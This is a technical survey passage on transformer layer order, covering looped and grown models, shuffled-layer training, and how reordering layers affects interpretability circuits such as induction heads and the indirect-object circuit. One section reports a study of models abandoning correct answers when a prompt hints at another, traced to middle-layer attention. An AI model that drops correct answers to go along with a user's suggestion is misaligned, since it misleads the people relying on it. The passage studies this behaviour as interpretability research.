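If a layer's weights can serve in several passes, one might ask whether a model needs so many different layers at all. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, trained looped and ordinary models on the same data. These are their results for models with the width of a 1.7-billion-weight design:

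| Distinct layers × passes | Held-out loss | Recall of facts | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 1 | 2.29 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| 4 × 6 | 2.12 | 15.1 | 33.8 |
| 12 × 1 | 2.01 | 17.3 | 35.4 |
| 12 × 2 | 2.07 | 15.3 | 41.2 |
| 24 × 1 | 1.96 | 18.6 | 34.6 |

Held-out loss is the average error in predicting new text, so lower is better. The simple reasoning tasks include copying words and tracking the value of a variable through several assignments.

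Running four layers six times closed about half of the gap in loss between a four-layer model and a 24-layer one, and nearly all of the gap on the reasoning tasks. With 12 layers, a second pass improved reasoning but made loss and recall worse. Extra passes seem to help with tasks that need several steps, while storing facts needs more weights. Kapl and colleagues did not tune the training settings for the looped models, which may have hurt those models' performance.

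Sukthanker and Cameron made a similar comparison with a model of 113 million weights. Adding a loop reduced the loss from 3.308 to 3.289, while using the same computation for additional distinct layers reduced it to 3.268. The loop again provided about half the benefit. So even when a model is trained with repeated layers, running a layer a second time only partly substitutes for adding a different one.

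Looping also affected how well a model tolerated reordering. When Kapl and colleagues swapped layers near the middle of the 24-step models, the version with four layers repeated six times lost much more performance than the ordinary one, possibly because each of the four layers has to do a larger share of the work in a pass, making neighbouring layers less alike. Another version, which had four separate layers at each end and looped only the four between them, tolerated swaps about as well as the ordinary model.

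### Models grown by copying layers

Depth growing starts several positions in a model with the same weights but then trains them separately, whereas looping keeps the weights shared. Developers begin by training a shallow model and insert copies of its middle layers at intervals. A grown model has the same architecture as an ordinary model of the same depth but needs only about 80 percent of the training computation, because the early stages of training use fewer layers.

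Kapl and colleagues tested two such methods, MIDAS and LIDAS, which differ in which layers they copy. The 24-layer LIDAS model scored 48.0 on the simple reasoning tasks, compared with 34.6 for the ordinary model, and was slightly better at recalling facts. The copied layers remained related to one another. Attention's contribution rose and fell in a cycle of four layers, which matches the size of the blocks used to grow the model. Every fourth layer also drew directly on a wide range of earlier layers, and the looped models had similar patterns.

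They then repeated a block of four middle layers in the finished models, which had not been trained for repetition. On a word-copying task, this raised the grown models' accuracy to as much as twice its original level, while the ordinary model rarely gained. The doubling is the best result among several choices of block and task, so it overstates the typical gain. The contrast between the models is more convincing, because the ordinary model was tested with the same choices. One extra pass through the block gave most of the improvement, a second usually gave the highest score, and further passes often lowered accuracy.

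Whether an untrained repeat helps therefore depends on how the model was trained. In a grown model, each block starts as a copy of a neighboring block. A block's output may then resemble its usual input, which would make a second pass less disruptive.

### Adding loops to an existing model

Training a large looped model from scratch is expensive, so several groups have added loops to existing models and fine-tuned them. Two papers from 2026 reach seemingly contradictory conclusions.

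Sukthanker and Cameron require a looped model to outperform two baselines. The first is the same model with the same further training but no loop. The second is the best use of the same amount of computation without a loop, such as letting the unlooped model write longer answers. In their main experiment, they repeated a quarter of the layers once in each of three Qwen3.5 models and averaged the scores on two sets of maths problems.

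| Model | Twin without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 44.2 | 48.3 |
| 4B | 82.7 | 82.3 |
| 9B | 86.5 | 85.9 |

Only the smallest model gained, and it also passed the second test. The 4B model gained nothing even on harder tests where the 9B model scored 6 to 13 points higher, so a lack of room to improve is probably not the only reason the larger models didn't gain.

Part of the small model's gain came from finishing more of its answers. Small models often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. A rule that ends the reasoning shortly before the token limit raised the twin's score by about 10 points, more than looping had. When both models used the rule, the looped model still scored higher, at 57.3 to the twin's 54.8.

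Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals*, report much larger gains. (This is a different group from the one that shuffled BERT's layers.) They ran the middle half of Qwen3-1.7B-Base three times, which doubles the computation per token. Their average score on seven maths and coding tests was 55.8, compared with 43.2 for the same model fine-tuned without a loop, an increase of 29.1 percent. Larger models improved too:

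| Model | Fine-tuned without loop | With Loop Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.1 | 60.6 |

Loop Residuals changes how layers receive earlier outputs, as well as the number of passes. In an ordinary loop, a layer receives everything from earlier passes through one combined stream. Loop Residuals gives each layer separate access to the outputs of different blocks in the current pass and the one before. A block's outputs in different passes are very similar, which is further evidence that it keeps a similar role as it repeats. To tell these outputs apart, the model also learns a label for each block and pass.

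The 29.1 percent gain would pass the first test that Sukthanker and Cameron propose, since the model without a loop was trained on the same data. But that model used half as much computation, both in training and in use. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned it on twice as much data, which roughly equalises the training computation. This raised its average score to 49.5 and closed half of the original 12.6-point gap.

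In their experiments, an ordinary looped model built on Huginn's design and trained on the original amount of data scored 49.0, slightly less than the unlooped model trained on twice the data. The two papers therefore agree more closely about ordinary loops than their headline results suggest.

The strongest evidence for Loop Residuals is that the looped 4B model scored 45.8, while the unlooped 8B model scored 42.9. A 4B model run at double the computation uses about as much as an 8B model run once, in both training and use. This comparison is close to the second test, and the looped model passed it at a size where Sukthanker and Cameron found no benefit.

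Differences in scale may also contribute. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on about 3.1 billion tokens and doubled the computation per token, while the post-training recipes of Sukthanker and Cameron used less than half a billion tokens and increased it by less than 30 percent. A comparison with an unlooped model that has the same additional connections would show how much of the gain comes from repeating layers and how much from giving them better access to earlier results.

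### Training in random order

Changing the order during training is a harsher test of roles than looping, because it takes away a layer's fixed neighbours. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024), in *LayerShuffle*, tried this with two 12-layer transformers for recognising images. They started from trained models and fine-tuned them with the layers in a new random order for every batch of images. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, averaged over five models each:

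| Model and order in use | Ordinary training | Shuffled training |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, original order | 82.6 | 75.2 |
| ViT-B/16, random order | 0.1 | 62.8 |
| DeiT-B, original order | 81.2 | 76.6 |
| DeiT-B, random order | 0.1 | 66.6 |

Both models' accuracy fell to chance when their layers ran in a random order, unless they had been trained with shuffled layers. Shuffled training recovered most of the accuracy, though ViT-B/16 still scored about 20 points below the ordinary model in its proper order. The shuffled BERT models also recovered with further training, but their task was easier because each had to learn only one new order.

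The layers behaved differently depending on their position. Freiberger and colleagues plotted the outputs of one layer for 1,000 images and found that they grouped roughly by the layer's current position, while the ordinary model showed no clear grouping. Giving each layer its position improved ViT-B/16 by less than a point and did nothing for DeiT-B, so the layers' input apparently already contained enough information.

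In another version, an added predictor identified a layer's position from its output 99.99 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because training rewarded the whole model for making positions easy to identify. The layers may have learned to output a signal for the predictor that they would not otherwise have produced.

A layer can also adapt to a new position without taking over the job normally done there. After shuffled training, layers tended to contribute most when they ran near their original position. Freiberger and colleagues conclude that a layer learns to reduce its output when its input is unfamiliar, so the skip connection passes the stream on almost unchanged. On this account, the model tolerates random order partly because misplaced layers contribute less. Both models still did better in the original order, a sign that the original roles remain. Models shuffled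 from the start of training might be organised differently.

Language models can also train with their layers slightly out of order. In *SkipPipe*, Blagoev, Chen and Ersoy (2025) divide a model into stages of consecutive layers on different computers, and save time by skipping some stages or changing their order for some batches of text. In a 12-layer test model with six stages, swapping two neighbouring stages during training hardly affected the loss. Swapping several stages, or stages further apart, did more harm, and so did skipping the first stage. Their method therefore always runs the first stage and allows at most one swap of neighbours at a time.

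Training of this kind makes layers much easier to leave out. Blagoev and colleagues report that perplexity worsened by only 7 percent when they ran half of a model trained with SkipPipe. Removing a single layer from GPT-2-Medium, which had no such training, did nearly as much harm in Garcia's tests. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it suggests that how much a model depends on any one layer is partly a result of how often it ran without that layer during training.

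## What the results imply for circuits

Most top predictions stayed the same when Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers, and Llama2-7B got worse only gradually as Sun and colleagues put more of its middle layers in random order. These results cast doubt on statements such as "layer 12 finds the subject of the sentence". If that were true, layer 12 should fail when it runs before the layers that supply its information, and anything that relies on layer 12 should fail when layer 12 runs after it.

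Reordering or repeating layers should damage some circuits more than others, depending on which layers carry out a circuit's steps and whether other components can do the same work. Researchers have traced a few circuits in enough detail to estimate the damage.

### The induction circuit

Text often repeats names and phrases, and an induction circuit helps a model continue the repetition. Suppose a story begins "Zorvek slept. Zor", and the model splits the invented name into the tokens "Zor" and "vek". The circuit raises the probability of "vek", even though the name never appeared in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as an attention head that, when a random sequence of tokens repeats, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit.

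An induction head can't do this alone. Every attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the current token's query, and it copies their values. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the circuit's work into five steps, the first two in one layer and the other three in a later layer:

1. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it.
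2. It writes that earlier token's identity to the residual stream, so the stream at "vek" now holds a record that "Zor" came before.
3. The induction head makes its query from the current token, its keys from these records, and its values from the tokens themselves.
4. The query from the second "Zor" matches the record at "vek".
5. The induction head copies "vek" to the current position, which raises its logit.

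Write $e(t_j)$ for the vector of the token at position $j$ and $r(t_{j-1})$ for the record of the token before it. After the previous-token head has run, the stream at position $j$ contains $e(t_j) + r(t_{j-1})$, and the induction head at position $i$ scores it by

$$s_{ij} = q\big(e(t_i)\big)\cdot k\big(r(t_{j-1})\big)$$

where $q$ and $k$ compute the query and the key. The score is high when $t_{j-1}$ and $t_i$ are the same token.

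If the induction head runs first, it has no record to match. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "vek" and the second "Zor" initially have no information in common, so nothing marks "vek" as the right place to attend. The previous-token head writes its record too late for the induction head to use. Running the two heads in parallel fails for the same reason, which explains why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

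*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes another version of the circuit. At the second "Zor", the earlier head finds the previous "Zor" and writes that token's position to the stream. The later head uses this position to attend to the token right after it. Here too, the later head depends on what the earlier one wrote.

Some tasks depend heavily on the circuit. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to guessing on made-up token sequences. A 3-billion-weight model still did better than chance, but much worse than before. Zeroing the same number of other heads did little harm. In larger models, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is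 more complex but still passes context from one layer to another and uses it to find the repeated sequence.

More heads contribute to induction than the standard tests identify. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much GPT-2 small benefits when a random sequence repeats. Freezing the outputs of the five known induction heads removed 60.8 percent of this benefit. Freezing a group of 30 heads that included those five removed 94.7 percent, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for similar random groups. Most of the additional heads had almost no effect when frozen alone.

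### Choosing the right name

A longer circuit in GPT-2 small predicts which of two people a sentence should name next. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes. The four classes below form the circuit's longest chain. Layer numbers start from 0. Those for the first two classes come from *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), which checked the circuit with a different method and confirmed most of it.

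| Heads | Layers | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 and 4 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Induction | 5 and 6 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", and write where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition | 7 and 8 | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence |
| Name mover | 9 and 10 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. When Wang and colleagues replaced the signal from these heads with one from a sentence about unrelated people, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Duplicate-token heads provide a shorter route by attending directly from the second "John" to the first.

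In the Zorvek example, an induction head supplies the next token, but in this circuit the induction heads mainly supply a position. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by patching in outputs from other sentences. Changing the position signal did nearly as much damage as disrupting the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the repeated name did less than 8 percent as much. The same head can therefore serve different purposes, depending on how later heads use its output.

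The circuit also has considerable redundancy. GPT-2 small normally gives the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name's. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about other people, and expected the circuit to fail. The difference between the logits fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over, including eight that the researchers named backup name movers. Four of these eight had already behaved much like name movers before the knockout, while the other four had attended to the names differently.

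Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the backups come from dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Their description of the circuit is incomplete. The circuit alone gave 87 percent of the full model's logit difference, but a search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. Some of the redundancy therefore lies outside the circuit's 26 heads.

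These layer numbers suggest why a swap might do so little harm. Each step in the table occupies two layers, so swapping two adjacent layers never cuts every route between steps. Swapping layers 8 and 9, for example, makes two name movers run before the S-inhibition heads in layer 8. But those name movers still receive the signal from layer 7, and the name mover in layer 10 receives both signals. If layers 4 and 5 are swapped, the induction heads in layer 5 still receive the record from layer 2, and the induction head in layer 6 receives the records from layers 2 and 4. A swap would therefore not remove a step from the circuit, but it would change the two layers' inputs in other ways, so the circuit might still work less well.

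### How many chains a new order breaks

Swapping two neighbouring layers in a 32-layer model reverses the order of one pair of layers and leaves the other 495 pairs unchanged. A circuit loses a step only if the later of the two layers uses what the earlier one writes. Even if every ability depended on a strict order of steps, most swaps of neighbours would leave most circuits in the right order.

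A random order is a harder test. Suppose a circuit has $k$ steps in $k$ different layers, all within the shuffled region. The $k!$ possible orders of those layers are equally likely, and only one lets each step use the one before, so the chain survives with probability

$$\frac{1}{k!}$$

When layers are shuffled at random, the chance that a chain of dependent steps in different layers stays in order is 1/2 for two steps and 1/6 for three, no matter how many other layers lie between them. A full reversal puts every step before the one it depends on, so no chain stays in order.

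Redundancy changes these figures a lot. Suppose each step exists in two layers, as in the GPT-2 circuit, and one copy of each step is enough. The chain then still works if at least one set of copies, one per step, is in the right order.

| Steps in the shuffled region | Random order, one layer per step | Random order, two layers per step | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 0% |
| 3 | 17% | 52% | 0% |
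| 4 | 4% | 25% | 0% |

Shuffling layers can change the order of two steps in a circuit only if both are in the shuffled region. Sun and colleagues kept the first and last few layers in place, so a circuit with its early step in layer 2 and its late step in layer 12 survives any order of layers 8 to 24, including the reverse, because layer 2 still runs first. Such a connection is plausible, since Csordás and colleagues found that the layers that use each other's output are not always neighbours.

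A rough model of Llama2-7B shows how the losses should grow with the number of layers changed. Suppose that every ability needs a two-step circuit without redundancy, and that the two steps are equally likely to be in any two of the 32 layers. Skipping a layer breaks a circuit if either step is missing, while reordering breaks it only if both steps lie in the changed region. These are the expected shares of broken circuits:

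| Middle layers changed | Random order | Reversed order | Skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 2% | 29% |
| 11 | 6% | 11% | 58% |
| 21 | 21% | 42% | 89% |

Random order does the least damage, reversal does more and skipping does the most, which is the ranking Sun and colleagues measured. The losses grow gradually even though every circuit in the model has a strict order, so a gradual decline under reordering is not evidence against circuits with ordered steps.

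The finding that reversing layers does more harm than shuffling them is not strong evidence for circuits. Any account in which disorder does harm would predict it, and Sun and colleagues explained it without assuming circuits. In the tabular models in *When Does Depth Help?*, reversing the layers did slightly less harm than shuffling them, contrary to the prediction.

Skipping layers is harder to reconcile with this picture than reordering them. Gromov and colleagues removed close to half the layers from Llama-2 models, and after a little retraining the models kept nearly all of their MMLU accuracy. In this rough model, removing 16 of 32 layers would break about three quarters of the circuits. Either the circuits that MMLU needs have backups, or their essential steps lie mostly in the layers that remained. Retraining may also have rebuilt some connections.

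Running the block 3-4 twice gives the order 1-2-3-4-3-4-5-6, which still contains 1-2-3-4-5-6 in order, so each step still runs after the one it needs. The dependence between steps therefore doesn't support Ng's claim that only repeating a whole block helps. The circuit that chooses between Mary and John spans nine layers, and those layers also contain heads unrelated to the task.

### Reasoning and long chains

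The calculation suggests that performance should drop most on tasks with many dependent steps. This fits the steep losses on GSM8K and ARC, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning depends more on layer order.

However, scores on GSM8K and ARC also fell fastest when layers were skipped, so these tasks may be more sensitive to any damage. A fairer measure of how much order matters would compare, for each task, the drop in score from reversing a group of layers with the drop from skipping it. If order matters especially for reasoning, the two drops should be closer in size on GSM8K than on HellaSwag.

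It is also unclear how long the chains inside a model are. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that questions combining more facts use deeper layers, though Curth and colleagues found that several models used more layers for longer chains of family relationships. If most circuits have only two or three steps in the middle of the model, the losses on GSM8K may come from the number of separate circuits its problems need rather than the length of any one circuit. If a problem required five unrelated two-step circuits, each without backups, a random layer order would keep all five in sequence only one time in 32.

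The results for each random order could reveal more than their average. In a frozen model, an order that reverses the two steps of a circuit breaks that circuit on every question. If an ability depended on a single two-step circuit, the model would keep it under about half of the random orders and lose it under the rest. Sun and colleagues averaged ten orders for each setting, which would make this split look like a moderate loss. Ten orders are also few for longer chains, since there is a 16 percent chance that none of them preserves a given three-step chain.

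### Losses that an average can hide

A circuit may also fail completely with little effect on the average. Suppose 5 percent of tokens need a certain circuit, and a rearranged model gets all of these wrong but predicts every other token as before. It still agrees with the original model on 95 percent of top predictions. The example is hypothetical, but 95 percent is the best result Lad and colleagues reported for swapping neighbouring layers. That result could reflect small disturbances across all kinds of text, or the complete loss of one ability.

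Perplexity hides the failure in a similar way. If the probability of the right token falls from 0.9 to 0.05 on those 5 percent of tokens and stays the same elsewhere, perplexity rises by a factor of

$$e^{0.05\,\ln(0.9/0.05)} \approx 1.16$$

An increase of 16 percent looks moderate, although the model has lost the ability entirely.

Copying shows how this could happen. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish induction heads that copy single tokens from others that copy whole words or concepts. They found that the token-level heads are vital for copying nonsense tokens, while the concept-level heads handle tasks such as translating single words. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. A paraphrase may be just as good in an ordinary story, but a booking code such as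 K7QX2 has no paraphrase, so disabling these heads would make the answer useless.

Researchers could look for such losses by testing a rearranged model on text that requires a known circuit. Repeated sequences of random tokens are especially suitable because only the repetition makes the second copy predictable. Researchers could find the layers that contain the previous-token heads and the induction heads, then compare layer orders that keep the previous-token heads first with orders that don't. If order is what matters, copying should collapse only in the orders that don't. If the model can still copy in those orders, it must have another way of doing so, which patching could trace.

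No published study appears to have traced a named circuit through a model with reordered or repeated layers. The calculations above therefore rely on circuits mapped in intact models and on rearrangement experiments that measured only overall performance.

### Locating a function in an intact model

Other kinds of swap do show that some functions depend on particular layers. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why language models give up correct answers when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". They compared checkpoints (saved copies) of two models, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, from before and after each model's final stage of reinforcement learning. The later checkpoint was usually more easily swayed.

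They then ran each checkpoint with the attention patterns that the other had produced on the same prompt, but only in six middle layers. The weights and the order of the layers stayed the same. Write $s$ for a checkpoint's susceptibility, which is how much the hint raises the probability of the suggested answer. The measure of success was

$$M = \frac{s_{\text{swapped}} - s_{\text{own}}}{s_{\text{donor}} - s_{\text{own}}}$$

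If a checkpoint's own susceptibility is 0.30, the donor's is 0.40 and the swap brings the recipient's to 0.37, then $M$ is 0.7. In the experiment, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both models, whichever checkpoint received the patterns. In each model, none of 20 random sets of six layers moved susceptibility by as much as 0.3 of the difference between the checkpoints. If the function were spread evenly through the model, a random set should have worked about as well.

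The random sets excluded the six middle layers, the layers with heads that attend to the suggested answer ("readers"), and the layer with the main head that passes on the answer's influence (the "writer"). With so many layers excluded, more of the random ones came from near the ends of the model, so the comparison is partly between the middle and the ends. In an earlier round with Tulu, random sets that happened to include the writer's layer, layer 17, moved 63 to 74 percent of the difference. The middle layers also failed a test that Gupta and colleagues had set in advance for that round.

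The experiment still traces much of the difference to a limited part of the model, though not to a single layer. In Tulu, changing attention only at the reader heads moved none of the difference. The experiment does not conflict with the reordering results, because it swapped attention patterns between matching layers of closely related models, so every layer kept its usual neighbours.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, also found a division of labour between layers in how GPT-2 small recalls facts. At the end of a prompt, they replaced one component's output with its output on a different prompt. Replacing the output of the first layer's MLP did much less harm when both prompts asked for the same relation, such as a person's citizenship, while replacing the output of layer 9's attention did much less harm when both prompts concerned the same subject. The early MLP therefore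 seems to carry information about the relation, and the later attention about the subject.

How important a component looks also depends on the intervention. Replacing the early MLP's output with one from an unrelated prompt dropped the correct answer to "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" from first place to 95th. On factual prompts, this MLP ranked first in importance among the model's 24 attention and MLP parts when tested by this kind of replacement, but ninth when tested by zeroing the output. Replacing its output did more damage than zeroing it. Guo and colleagues therefore define a component's role relative to a task and an intervention.

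### Functions that change layers

A function can also move to another layer during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They scored attention heads on specific behaviours, such as successor behaviour (for example, raising the logit of "Friday" after "Thursday").

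In Pythia-160M, the main successor head was in layer 5 for most of training. Towards the end it lost this behaviour, just as a head in layer 11, the last layer, began to show more of it. A name mover head in layer 4 also stopped behaving like one after about 30 billion tokens. The model's performance did not fall when these heads changed. Self-repair may have helped keep performance stable, but Tigges and colleagues left the cause open.

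They then checked whether the method for choosing the indirect object had changed along with the heads. For each link in the circuit, they measured the share of the earlier heads' total effect that came from the expected heads. Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed fairly steady. They were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that act directly on the output. So the overall method stayed in place even after some of the heads that had carried it out stopped doing so.

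Models of different sizes used much the same method, with some variation. The circuit in Pythia-160M lacked the duplicate-token heads that the larger models used. The evidence covers simple tasks in one family of models, and Tigges and colleagues think the results might differ on harder tasks, which allow more ways to reach an answer.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes two five-layer models trained separately on a task that requires following two links. Both learned the same four essential steps, but in different layers. One model also had three helper components and the other had one, so the amount of redundancy can differ even between models with the same design.

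The carrier can also be something other than an ordinary attention head. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports on models with a built-in component that copies text directly. At 1.7 billion weights, these models formed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but copied random sequences better. The built-in component did much of the copying that induction heads would otherwise learn to do.

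### Three meanings of "fixed function"

The claim that layer 12 has a fixed function can mean that the function is tied to that layer number, that it must come after the functions it depends on and before those that depend on it, or that the layer turns its usual input into a particular kind of output. The evidence bears on these three claims quite differently.

Layer numbers are the least secure part of a circuit description. They can describe one finished model accurately, as the work on misleading hints suggests, and they may stay accurate through some later training. But a function can move between layers earlier in training, or sit in a different layer in another model. Backup heads also make it risky to infer that only one layer performs a function. The reordering experiments add little to this, because moving a layer moves its weights too. If layer 12 still works when it runs thirteenth,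 the same weights are performing the function in a new position.

Circuits mainly require each component to run after the components whose output it uses. An induction head can be in almost any layer, provided that an earlier layer has written the information it needs. Swapping adjacent layers hardly tests this claim because it keeps nearly all of these dependencies in order. The losses from random and reversed orders are roughly what we would expect if the claim were true. The looped models that Blayney and colleagues studied also fit it, because their layers kept their roles while running many times in the same sequence. A known circuit that still worked after its layers ran in reverse would be a serious counterexample, provided that the model had no other route to the answer.

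Layer order may matter much less in some parts of a model. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B barely use each other's output, so reordering those layers may break few chains of dependent steps.

The safest claim about a layer describes what it does with its usual input. A frozen layer has fixed weights, so the same input always gives the same output. Reordering changes the input, so it can't refute this claim. It can test the stronger claim that the description still holds for unfamiliar input. The MLPs in the first half of GPT-2 and Pythia are evidence against the stronger claim, because after a swap they behaved more like the MLPs they had displaced.

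A name mover that ran before the S-inhibition heads could still copy a name, but without their signal it would have no reliable way to attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Wang and colleagues tested the copying by taking the residual stream at a name just after the first layer's MLP and passing it straight through the part of a name mover that copies. The right name was among the top five tokens in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Copying therefore works even on the residual stream from eight or more layers before the one the head normally reads.
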